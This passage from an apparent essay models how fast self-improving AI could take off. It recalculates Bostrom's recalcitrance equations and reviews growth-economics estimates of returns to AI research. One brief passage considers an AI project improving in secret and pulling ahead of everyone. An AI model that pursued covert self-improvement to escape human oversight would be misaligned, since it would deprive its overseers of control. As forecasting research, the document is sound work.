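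But a company can also use the 100 units for a more capable model that would previously have taken 400. An experiment at the new frontier then takes as many units as one at the old frontier did, so the company can't run any more of them than before. Whether more efficient experiments remove the bottleneck depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from models much smaller than the largest ones.

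The evidence is mixed on whether progress in algorithms depends on near-frontier experiments. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. Forethought adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it didn't. This is a good argument against a strict bottleneck, but it doesn't show that progress would continue with fixed hardware, because total computing power and the number of researchers both grew greatly over those years.

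The value of some improvements becomes clear only at a large scale. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when it uses little. Researchers limited to small experiments might have underrated it.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power went into developing 36 such discoveries, drawn from the main training stage of two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that used significant resources, the computing power required doubled every year. Over a longer period, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Together, these rates suggest that the experiments have been growing,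 but more slowly than the largest models, which falls between the two versions that Whitfill and Wu tested. With fixed hardware, a requirement that keeps doubling would still become a constraint eventually, and sooner if AI sped up discoveries.

Forethought tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that AI could increase effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. It expects computing power to matter little at first and much more after the first few tenfold increases.

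Developers could replace much of this guesswork with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. A cheaper experiment would vary the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost nothing while doubling both achieved a lot, computing power would be a required input.

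### Three feedback loops

An AI could eventually provide its own computing power. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops, each automating more of the work that goes into AI. Their figures are rough judgments and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delays | Chance that the loop alone keeps accelerating | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
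| Software | All AI research and engineering | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research on better chips and chipmaking | Months to adapt factories, many months to make the chips | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold |

In Bostrom's terms, each loop moves work from O(world) to O(system). An AI that ran all the loops would come much closer to working alone than one that only wrote its own software, but its improvement would depend on slower processes.

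Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software work first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another, and testing an idea often takes a physical experiment. Chip production also needs capable robots. But of the three, chip production is the most likely to keep accelerating, because doubling the number of robots doubles how fast they can build more, and better robots would speed this up further.

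Revenue and investment already pay for more chips, so developers can get more computing power without waiting for robots. This can continue for a while as the leading developers take a larger share of the world's supply. After that, their growth will depend on how quickly people can build factories and data centres.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. The largest data centres can take longer. Meta's Hyperion, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, has a lead time of four to five years. However, Crusoe planned to expand its Abilene site to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction.

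More advanced technology could shorten these delays. Davidson and colleagues note that a population of fruit flies, including their brains, can double in days, so physics doesn't rule out very quickly producing something that computes. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can, and today's slower factories would first have to build the machines that make chips that fast.

The authors find three sequences fairly plausible. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before progress slows. In the gradual one, software and chip research can't sustain an acceleration, so progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as AI and robots expand chip production. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly, then its improvement slows, and further acceleration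 has to wait for new chips and factories.

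## Recalculating the take-off time with each part relaxed

In late 2026 no AI met any part of Bostrom's assumption. People still did essential work on AI systems, developers used much of their models' capability to serve customers, and improvement took computing power as well as intelligence. A forecaster can find out how much each of these departures matters by changing one thing at a time in the two scenarios in Box 4. Bostrom didn't do this, so the altered figures here are new calculations.

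In Box 4's constant-recalcitrance case, the AI works alone and its intelligence rises a thousandfold in 6.9k, where k is the time it would take to double its intelligence if it kept working at its starting level of effort. In the falling-recalcitrance case, people keep supplying a constant effort c. The AI starts at the crossover, where its intelligence I equals c, and its intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. Here c is 0.0385 per month, so 1/c is 26 months.

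Nearly all the calculations use a method that Ord's paper for Forethought applies to intelligence explosions. If intelligence rises at a pace f(I), a small gain dI takes a time of dI/f(I). Adding up these times from the starting level to the final one gives

t = ∫ dI/f(I)

If the total stays finite however high the final level is, intelligence becomes infinite at a definite date.

### A smaller share for self-improvement

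If the AI applies only a share s of its capability to improving itself, and recalcitrance is constant, the equation becomes dI/dt = sI/k and every doubling takes 1/s times as long. An AI that applies a tenth of its capability to improving itself takes 69k instead of 6.9k to become a thousand times as capable.

With falling recalcitrance the effect is much smaller. The equation is now

dI/dt = (c + sI)I

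and adding up the times from I = c to infinity gives

t = ln((1 + s)/s) ÷ c

The take-off takes 18 months if s is 1, 28.5 months if s is 0.5, 62 months if s is 0.1 and 120 months if s is 0.01. Cutting the share s from 1 to 0.01 makes the take-off less than seven times as long.

We can see why by rewriting the equation in terms of J = sI, the effort the AI contributes. Multiplying both sides by s gives dJ/dt = (c + J)J, which is Bostrom's original equation with J in place of I. So once J reaches c, the infinite value is 18 months away, whatever the share. An AI with a smaller share has to become more intelligent before it contributes that much. With s = 0.1, it must become ten times as intelligent as at the start, which takes 44 months, and people contribute most of the effort in that time. Halving the share adds at most 18 months, because people alone could double the AI's intelligence in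 18 months.

A developer that held the share at a tenth would therefore get an extra 44 months before the crossover, but no extra time after it. People could still use the delay to prepare, though they would have to prepare for an AI that was ten times as intelligent at the crossover.

The share of its intelligence that an AI applies to improving itself matters far more if the AI works alone. If that share is s, its intelligence follows dI/dt = sI² and becomes infinite after 26/s months. That is nearly 22 years for s = 0.1 and 216 years for s = 0.01.

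### Outside help

If recalcitrance falls, removing all outside help delays the point at which intelligence becomes infinite from 18 months to 26, as calculated earlier. Adding help to the scenario with constant recalcitrance gives dI/dt = (c + I)/k. If the helpers match the AI's effort at the start, the thousandfold rise takes k × ln(1001/2), or 6.2k, instead of 6.9k. The help saves little time because it doubles the pace only at the start and makes up about a thousandth of the effort by the end.

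Help of this kind can only shorten a take-off. In Katja Grace's chart in *Superintelligence 6*, the self-reliant project is quicker than the one with help only because Grace starts both at the same pace. Both projects start at a tenth of the world's size.

Bostrom's falling recalcitrance reproduces this result. Let the world's effort be c and let each project start at 0.1c:

- The project with help follows dI/dt = (c + I)I and takes 62 months.
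- An unaided project that is equally good at improving itself follows dI/dt = I². It starts at a much slower pace and takes 260 months.
- An unaided project that starts at the same pace as the one with help has to be 11 times as good at improving itself. It follows dI/dt = 11I² and takes 24 months.

Grace's chart compares the projects that take 62 and 24 months. It holds the pace of progress fixed, which is the right comparison for a forecaster who has measured how fast a project is progressing but doesn't know how much of that progress comes from the project itself and how much from outside. A forecaster who wants to know what would happen if a project cut itself off from the world should instead hold its ability fixed, and will find that isolation slows the project down.

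Both calculations keep outside effort constant, but it could grow too. A commenter on Grace's post points out that even very fast growth doesn't guarantee a crossover, because a huge project might still trade with the rest of society and benefit from its innovations. The rest of society would include other AI projects, which might be growing just as fast.

Suppose rival projects improve in step with the AI and always contribute nine times as much to its improvement as it does. If the total effort starts at 2c, as at Bostrom's crossover, the AI's intelligence follows dI/dt = 10I² from a starting level of 0.2c and becomes infinite after 13 months, five months sooner than in Box 4. The crossover never happens, because the AI only ever supplies a tenth of the effort, so a forecaster can't rely on it as a warning of an explosion.

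### A required input that doesn't grow

Help from outside adds to the AI's effort, but a shortage of something the AI needs makes that effort less productive. Cunningham and colleagues list three activities that could run short of computing power: researchers' experiments, running the AI itself, and training the next model. How much a shortage matters depends on how far intelligence can make up for it.

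Suppose the AI works alone, the supply of the required input is fixed, and intelligence (I) and effort both start at 1. If only intelligence matters, effort equals I, and a thousandfold rise in intelligence takes the usual time of 6.9k.

In a milder kind of dependence, effort rises only as the square root of intelligence. This is what the formula in the previous section gives when the elasticity of substitution is 1 and labour and computing power have equal weight. With constant recalcitrance,

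dI/dt = √I/k, so t = 2k × (√1000 − 1) = 61k

Each doubling now takes 1.4 times as long as the last. Yudkowsky allows for this kind of outcome in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he writes that recursion "doesn't necessarily hockey-stick".

If the AI can't increase its effective effort at all without more of the required input, effort stays at 1. Intelligence then rises by the same amount in every period, so the thousandfold rise takes 999k, about 145 times as long as in Box 4.

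Falling recalcitrance makes all of these cases faster. The AI that needs nothing else becomes infinitely intelligent after 26 months, and the one whose effort grows with the square root of its intelligence does so after 52. So even a required input that weakens the feedback this much doesn't prevent the infinite value if each unit of intelligence keeps getting easier to add. When effort can't rise at all, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 18 months, and takes 179 months, or about 15 years, to rise a thousandfold.

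A limit on the total speed-up falls between these cases. If AI accelerates 90% of the work and the remaining 10% always takes people the same time, Amdahl's law caps the pace at ten times its original level:

effort = 10I/(I + 9)

With the limit of ten, the thousandfold rise takes 106k if recalcitrance is constant and 41 months if it falls. The square-root case takes 61k and 50 months respectively, so it is faster with constant recalcitrance but slower with falling recalcitrance. When recalcitrance is constant, the AI spends most of its time on the last few doublings, where the limit slows it most. When recalcitrance falls, the early doublings take longest, and the AI is still far from the limit. A forecaster who has found a bottleneck therefore also has to ask when it would start to matter.

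### Recalcitrance that rises

Benthall lets recalcitrance increase with intelligence, in the same way that Bostrom lets effort increase with it:

dI/dt = (α₁I + β₁)/(α₂I + β₂)

The top of the fraction is the effort and the bottom is the recalcitrance. When I is very large, the β terms hardly matter and the pace settles at α₁/α₂, so growth becomes linear. Benthall expects this because a system might find the easy improvements first and then have to search harder for each new one.

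If outsiders contribute a lot at the start, when improvement is still easy, the pace begins above its limit and falls toward it. Benthall writes that the pace approaches the limit from below, but that is true only for some positive choices of the four numbers. In both cases, the feedback stops producing acceleration.

In the simplest version, the AI works alone, its intelligence I starts at 1, and recalcitrance is kI. Doubling intelligence doubles both effort and recalcitrance, so intelligence grows at a constant rate of 1/k and takes 999k to rise a thousandfold. Adding constant outside help equal to the AI's initial effort reduces this only to 993k.

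Smaller increases in recalcitrance slow the rise in intelligence much less. If recalcitrance grows as a power of intelligence and only doubles while intelligence rises a thousandfold, the rise takes 10k instead of 6.9k. If it increases 32-fold, the rise takes 61k. These results support Bostrom's claim that a moderate increase in recalcitrance is compatible with a fast take-off, provided k is small.

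Benthall concludes that linear growth would mean no intelligence explosion, and therefore much less risk of catastrophe, though he says the argument isn't decisive. The risk depends on k as well as the shape of the curve. With linear growth, a thousandfold rise takes 83 years if k is a month, which is plenty of time to respond, but less than three hours if k is 10 seconds.

### Earning money for hardware

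A share s below 1 has so far meant that the AI's other work contributes nothing to its improvement. But the AI could use the other work to pay for computers. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, treats this as a choice between two activities. The AI can improve its own software, S, or earn money to buy hardware, H. In the general version of the model, its intelligence depends on

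S^m × H^n

where m and n measure how much each input matters. Hoffman finds that intelligence grows fastest if the AI spends a fraction m/(m + n) of its effort on software and the rest on earning money. If both inputs matter equally, it should spend half its time on paid work, whatever hardware costs, as long as the price stays constant.

When intelligence equals this product, growth is exponential if m + n is 1, reaches infinity if the sum is higher, and is slower than exponential if it is lower. (In Hoffman's first example, intelligence is only the logarithm of S × H. The even split is still best, but growth is slower than linear.)

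The exponential case shows what would happen if an AI followed Bostrom's assumption too literally. Suppose m and n are both ½, so that I = √(SH), both inputs start at 1, and the AI's full effort would raise either input at a rate of 2I/k. An AI that splits its effort evenly raises each at I/k, so they stay equal to each other and to I. Its intelligence follows dI/dt = I/k, as in Box 4, and rises a thousandfold in 6.9k.

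An AI that spends all its effort on software starts at the same pace. But its hardware stays at 1, so its intelligence is √S, and the equation becomes dI/dt = 1/k. The thousandfold rise in intelligence then takes 999k. In this model, an AI that works on its own design full-time takes 145 times as long to take off as one that divides its time between design and paid work.

Hoffman also considers an AI project that pays profits to investors instead of reinvesting everything. The best split of the remaining effort is unchanged, but if half of all the effort goes to investors, each doubling takes twice as long and the thousandfold rise takes 13.8k. A project could also borrow to buy more hardware. If the inputs are equally important, this works until borrowed money supplies half of the total effort. At that point the AI is working on software full-time, and further loans can buy only hardware.

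The AI's best split of effort between hardware and software changes if its wages rise or hardware gets cheaper, although Hoffman argues that it stays the same. He also finds that the ratio of hardware to software should then keep rising, and the AI can achieve that only by putting more of its effort into hardware. If its wages rose as fast as its software improved, and both inputs mattered equally, it should spend a third of its effort on software, not half. The original split is a good approximation only if the AI improves much faster than wages and prices change.

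In Bostrom's scenario, a project that improves mostly by itself, in secret, might pull far ahead of everyone else. The model implies that if trade is the faster route, the most successful AI is one whose progress depends on the wider economy.

### Rounds that take a minimum time

In all these equations, the AI benefits from each improvement immediately, but Ord expects each round of improvement to take some minimum time. Recalculating the scenario with falling recalcitrance on that basis means keeping the AI's effort constant during each round and adding the whole improvement at the end.

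With rounds of one month, the AI passes the thousandfold mark at the end of the 23rd month instead of in the 18th. With rounds of three months, roughly the time it takes to train a leading model, it passes the mark after ten rounds, or 30 months. Its intelligence never becomes infinite in either case.

Even these figures assume very productive rounds, since intelligence increases 13-fold in the last three-month round. If each round could at most double intelligence, the thousandfold rise would take 14 rounds, or 42 months. Growth would be faster than exponential for about the first two years, then exponential, with intelligence doubling every three months. Ord considers a similar sequence quite plausible, in which growth speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, then continues at a steady exponential rate once they can't get any shorter.

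### The results together

The table lists the main results. A dash means that the change doesn't apply to that scenario or that the calculation covers only the other scenario.

| Change to Box 4 | Constant recalcitrance: thousandfold rise | Falling recalcitrance: thousandfold rise | Falling recalcitrance: infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9k | 18 months | 18 months |
| Share of 0.5 | 13.8k | 28.5 months | 28.5 months |
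| Share of 0.1 | 69k | 62 months | 62 months |
| Share of 0.01 | 691k | 117 months | 120 months |
| Constant outside help added | 6.2k | – | – |
| Outside help removed | – | 26 months | 26 months |
| AI alone, effort can rise at most tenfold | 106k | 41 months | never |
| AI alone, effort is the square root of I | 61k | 50 months | 52 months |
| AI alone, effort can't rise | 999k | 179 months | never |
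| Recalcitrance doubles over the whole rise | 10k | – | – |
| Recalcitrance rises in proportion to I | 999k | – | – |
| Three-month rounds | – | 30 months | never |
| Three-month rounds, each at most a doubling | – | 42 months | never |

Each row changes one part of a scenario, except the rows for required inputs, in which the AI also works alone. In the scenario with falling recalcitrance, those rows should therefore be compared with the 26-month take-off without outside help.

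A forecaster can't combine two changes by multiplying their effects. With constant recalcitrance, a share of 0.1 makes the take-off ten times as long, and square-root effort makes it about nine times as long. Together they make it 28 times as long, rather than the 89 times that multiplying would give, because under square-root effort, cutting the AI's labour to a tenth reduces its effective effort only to about a third.

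In the column for constant recalcitrance, the choice of k matters far more than anything else. The longest time in the column is about 160 times the shortest, while the values of k considered in earlier sections, from 10 seconds to 10 years, differ by a factor of about 30 million. Nobody has measured k. The other columns give times in months, which look more definite, but they all depend on Bostrom's assumption that people alone would double the system's capability every 18 months.

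The equation is also open to doubt. One reader in Grace's group asked in *Superintelligence 6* why the pace of improvement should equal effort divided by recalcitrance, when Bostrom's argument requires only that it rise with effort and fall with recalcitrance. And each row holds its altered part constant throughout the take-off, but a real developer would change the AI's share as its prospects changed, and would buy more computing power if a shortage held the AI back.

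A forecaster also couldn't pick the right row just by watching early progress, because several rows could fit the same few months of data and still give take-off times that differ by years. Ord gives the example of an AI whose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. Someone using the standard equations might conclude that its capability was heading for an infinite value. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would grow more than a thousandfold in 14 months but would stay finite at every date.

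## Using economic models that include people and computing power

Every take-off time calculated so far depends on a recalcitrance that nobody has measured. Economists who study growth avoid this problem by comparing how fast research effort has grown with how fast the technology has improved, using records of both. For AI, this comparison replaces Bostrom's k with a ratio of two growth rates. Such models can also include human researchers and computing power from the start.

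### Ideas get harder to find

In most fields, each advance takes more research than the last. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where the easy fish go first and the time between catches grows from minutes to days or weeks. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity across the American economy halves every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort in that time to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

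Thorstad uses this rule against Bostrom's expectation of low recalcitrance. AIs doing research might cope better than people with one cause of the decline, the growing stock of knowledge a researcher has to master. But they would still face the problem that the easier discoveries have already been made. Even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck, such as the mining, factories and energy that better hardware requires, is enough to slow the process.

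Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on Bostrom, because hyperbolic growth over several orders of magnitude would be extraordinary. Anyone who predicts it needs excellent evidence, and showing that it is possible isn't enough. Thorstad counts five reasons in Bostrom's book for expecting low recalcitrance. Three are plausible but don't support an explosion: developers could streamline the first computer emulation of a human brain, give an AI more to read, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad thinks the other two only restate the hope that recalcitrance will be low. They are that one clever software insight might be enough, and that an AI might suddenly become able to apply general reasoning to its own design.

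This is a fair criticism of the book, but a weaker argument against a fast take-off. Research can speed up while ideas get harder to find, as long as the supply of researchers grows fast enough. Thorstad's own example of computer chips can illustrate this. Doubling their capacity took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. At one doubling every two years, there were 21 or 22 doublings in that time, and each took about 14% more research than the one before.

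Human researchers don't multiply when chips improve, so the industry had to hire more of them. Suppose the researchers had instead been AIs running on a fixed number of the latest chips. Each doubling of chip capacity would have doubled their labour, while the next doubling needed only 14% more, so it would have taken 57% as long. This example ignores the time it takes to build factories and doesn't address Thorstad's point that capacity isn't intelligence. But progress can still accelerate despite an eighteenfold fall in research productivity if the researchers multiply along with the technology.

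### Replies to the sceptics

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author answer critics such as Thorstad. They distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend but would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using evidence on progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

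The distinction matters because Thorstad argues mainly against growth that continues over many orders of magnitude. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A forecast of a tenfold or hundredfold rise therefore needs less support than a forecast of a millionfold one.

Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier paper on the whole economy, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), finds that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth if AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. Explosive growth here means that world output rises by about 30% a year, roughly ten times the historical rate.

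Their result survives the rule that ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI workers and machines do all the work, and that doubling their number multiplies output by 2^α if technology stays the same. The larger workforce also does more research. Using Bloom and colleagues' figures, Erdil and Besiroglu take the return on research to be 0.32, so doubling the research input multiplies the level of technology by 2^0.32. Output then rises by a factor of

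2^α × 2^0.32 = 2^(α + 0.32)

If α is above 0.68, output more than doubles. The economy can then more than double its AI workers and machines in the next round, so growth accelerates.

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the 0.32 comes from past research and would probably fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. It also argues that gains in one industry don't produce the same gains across the economy. A pizzeria that gets more productive as it grows will eventually run out of people who want more pizza, and some of what it has learned won't help anyone make hamburgers. The Foundation expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but doubts that growth could stay at 30%.

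These objections are stronger against a forecast of economic growth than against a forecast of AI progress. An AI company can use a more efficient training algorithm in its own work whether or not the public wants it. According to the critique itself, the feedback might work for research output even if it doesn't work for the economy.

Explosive growth in this sense is also slower than it sounds. At a steady 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years and takes 26 years to rise a thousandfold. If we used output as a measure of intelligence, that would be a slow take-off in Bostrom's classification. Erdil and Besiroglu's result also applies only once AI can do most human work, so it doesn't give a start date for the growth.

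### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, apply the same reasoning to AI software alone. They keep hardware fixed and ask how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research (all the research done so far) doubles. Efficiency is the amount of AI work a given amount of computing power delivers.

If AIs do all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. With returns above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the stock of research they have to double, so each doubling takes less time than the last. With returns below 1, each doubling takes longer.

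Their measure can be translated into Bostrom's equation. Write q for the returns, C for cumulative research and I for efficiency, so that I = C^q. The AIs add to C at a rate proportional to I, on the assumption that twice as many of them do research twice as fast. In suitable units, this gives

dI/dt = I^(2 − 1/q)

Bostrom's constant recalcitrance then corresponds to returns of exactly 1, and Benthall's rising recalcitrance to returns of one half. Bostrom's falling recalcitrance requires infinite returns, because in that scenario constant effort keeps doubling the AI's intelligence at the same pace, no matter how much research has already been done.

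Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the published estimates of the returns, which have central values from about 0.8 to 4. The table shows how each doubling of efficiency compares with the one before, and how long ten doublings would take if the first took one unit of time.

| Returns | Where the figure comes from | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
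|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Benthall's rising recalcitrance | 2 | 1,023 |
| 0.83 | Estimate from computer chess | 1.15 | 21 |
| 1 | Bostrom's constant recalcitrance | 1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | Estimate from computer vision | 0.89 | 6.3 |
| 1.89 | Estimate from language models | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Top of Eth and Davidson's range | 0.59 | 2.5 |
| Infinite | Bostrom's falling recalcitrance | 0.5 | 2 |

The estimates lie on both sides of Bostrom's constant-recalcitrance case, and even the highest falls short of the case with falling recalcitrance. They are also very uncertain. The range is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and 0.53 to 1.12 for chess, so each field could be close to the point where acceleration stops.

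Eth and Davidson start from full automation, so they keep the first part of Bostrom's assumption for research labour. People have already supplied the chips but contribute nothing to the research. A forecaster therefore can't use the measure to work out when acceleration would begin, or what happens while AI still needs people for some of the work. The measure also leaves out experiments. Ho and Whitfill found that including them could cut the returns to about a third of their value, which would lower even the figure for language models to about 0.6.

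In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a central estimate of 1.2 for the returns, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, to forecast the explosion's speed and size. They also have to judge how much AI would speed up progress once it took over the research, and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They guess there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

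A year here means a year of total AI progress at recent rates, from both better software and more computing power. Tadepalli cites estimates that training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year and that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved every 8.4 months. At those rates, three years of progress is roughly an 1,800-fold increase in effective training compute. Making that much progress in a few months would be a moderate take-off, but the forecast starts from the point when AI has fully automated the research.

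### Tasks that AI can and can't do

Tadepalli builds a model that doesn't require full automation. The standard approach adds up research labour into a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a very good one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

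In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks. A fixed number of people, L, can do all of them, while AI can do only a share α, which is called its capability. The AIs run on a fixed stock of computing power, and their efficiency is the amount of work each unit of it does on the tasks they can perform. Efficiency multiplied by the stock gives effective compute, X, which Tadepalli measures as an equivalent number of researchers. If an AI gets better at a task it could already do, its efficiency rises, not its capability.

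The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so their elasticity of substitution σ is below 1. People concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, as long as AI supplies more work on each of its own tasks than people can on theirs. Total research is then

R = [α^(1/σ) X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the formula for labour and equipment from the earlier discussion of required inputs, except that the weights change as AI takes over more tasks.

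However large X becomes, research can't exceed a ceiling:

maximum research = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation. With that value, if AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10^(1/0.39), or about 370 times what the people could do alone. If σ is close to zero, so that no task can make up for another, the ceiling falls to ten times, because people can put ten times as much work into each remaining task. This is the limit that Amdahl's law gives.

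| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with σ near 0 | Ceiling with σ = 0.5 | Ceiling with σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 130,000 times |

Nobody has estimated σ for AI labour and human researchers, so these very different ceilings are all possible. Tadepalli allows values up to 0.83, and at 0.83 the ceiling would be about 760,000 times with 90% of tasks automated.

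Research productivity gets close to a high ceiling only if there is enough AI labour. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, AI labour equivalent to ten times the human staff makes research 11 times as productive. A hundred times the staff makes it 68 times as productive, and a thousand times the staff makes it about 207 times as productive.

### Why both capability and efficiency have to improve

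Research raises the level of AI technology, A, according to a second equation:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is a constant that sets the overall pace, and the exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the amount of research less than doubles the rate of progress. Copies of the same AI might duplicate one another's work more than different people would, since they have the same blind spots.

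The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. Developers have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data and balancing model size and the amount of data better.

As technology improves, efficiency grows in proportion to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). Whether progress can keep accelerating depends on two returns:

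efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ [(1 − σ)β]

The efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, much as in Eth and Davidson's measure. The capability returns are likewise the number of times the ceiling doubles. A software intelligence explosion occurs in the model only if both are above 1.

If efficiency is the only thing that improves fast enough, AI produces more and more work on its own tasks while people's output on theirs fails to keep up. Research stays close to the ceiling, which rises too slowly to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that are hardest to improve come to determine overall growth.

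If capability is the only thing that improves fast enough, the ceiling rises but there isn't enough AI labour to reach it. For example, if the available chips can do the work of a hundred researchers, extending the AI's abilities from half the tasks to nearly all of them spreads the same labour more thinly. Total research can never exceed L + X, so it can't keep growing fast unless X does.

Unlike Bostrom's assumption, the model has people always keep some of the tasks. Progress can still accelerate indefinitely if their share shrinks fast enough. A forecaster can therefore predict an explosion without assuming that AI works alone, but needs evidence about how quickly AI is taking over the remaining work.

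### Estimating the returns

Nobody can observe η, μ, λ or β directly, but over a period of steady growth the returns equal ratios of growth rates that people can measure. For efficiency, the ratio is

growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

Both rates are continuously compounded, so AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while the research staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to sustain acceleration.

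The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight is on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half. Two of them imply growth of 0.92 and 0.99 a year, but the third, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies 0.09. With the price data alone, the efficiency returns would be 1.36 instead of 1.07.

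Tadepalli measures capability with METR's time horizon. An AI's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this measure with data on how research work divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

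Some of the growth in time horizons came from larger training runs, which couldn't keep growing if hardware were fixed. Tadepalli therefore attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software. The capability returns still come out at 3.45, far above the threshold of 1.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. The estimate of how much work lies in long tasks depends on just 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours, while real research includes projects that last months. METR's tasks are also better specified than most real research. Setting σ close to zero reduces the capability returns to about 1.3. If long tasks also make up as much of the work as Tadepalli's range allows, the returns fall to about 0.5 and no explosion occurs.

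Tadepalli handles this uncertainty by running the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline estimate | Range containing 95% of results | Share of results above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, and in 7% the reverse happens. The 49% is the share of results from input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against treating it as the probability of an explosion, because different reasonable ranges would give a different share.

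The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

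### An explosion that takes years

Tadepalli asks whether progress would accelerate but doesn't forecast how long that progress would take. The equation for returns can give a rough estimate if AI labour is the limiting input and doubling that labour doubles the pace of progress. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of efficiency takes 96% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes nine months, in line with the recent pace, efficiency would rise a thousandfold in about six years and become infinite in 17 years.

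If AI instead makes progress ten times as fast at the start, the thousandfold rise takes about seven months, even though the returns are the same. As with Bostrom's k, the starting pace can determine whether an explosion is moderate or slow, so a forecaster who knows only that the returns exceed 1 can't tell how soon anything dramatic would happen.

In Tadepalli's model, any progress that keeps accelerating in this way also reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord's objection in Forethought's paper, that each round takes some minimum time, applies here too. If rounds took a few months, the six-year figure would hardly change, but the 17-year figure would become meaningless.

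### Computing power for experiments and training

Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power used to run AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would prevent an explosion. Tadepalli calls computing power for experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

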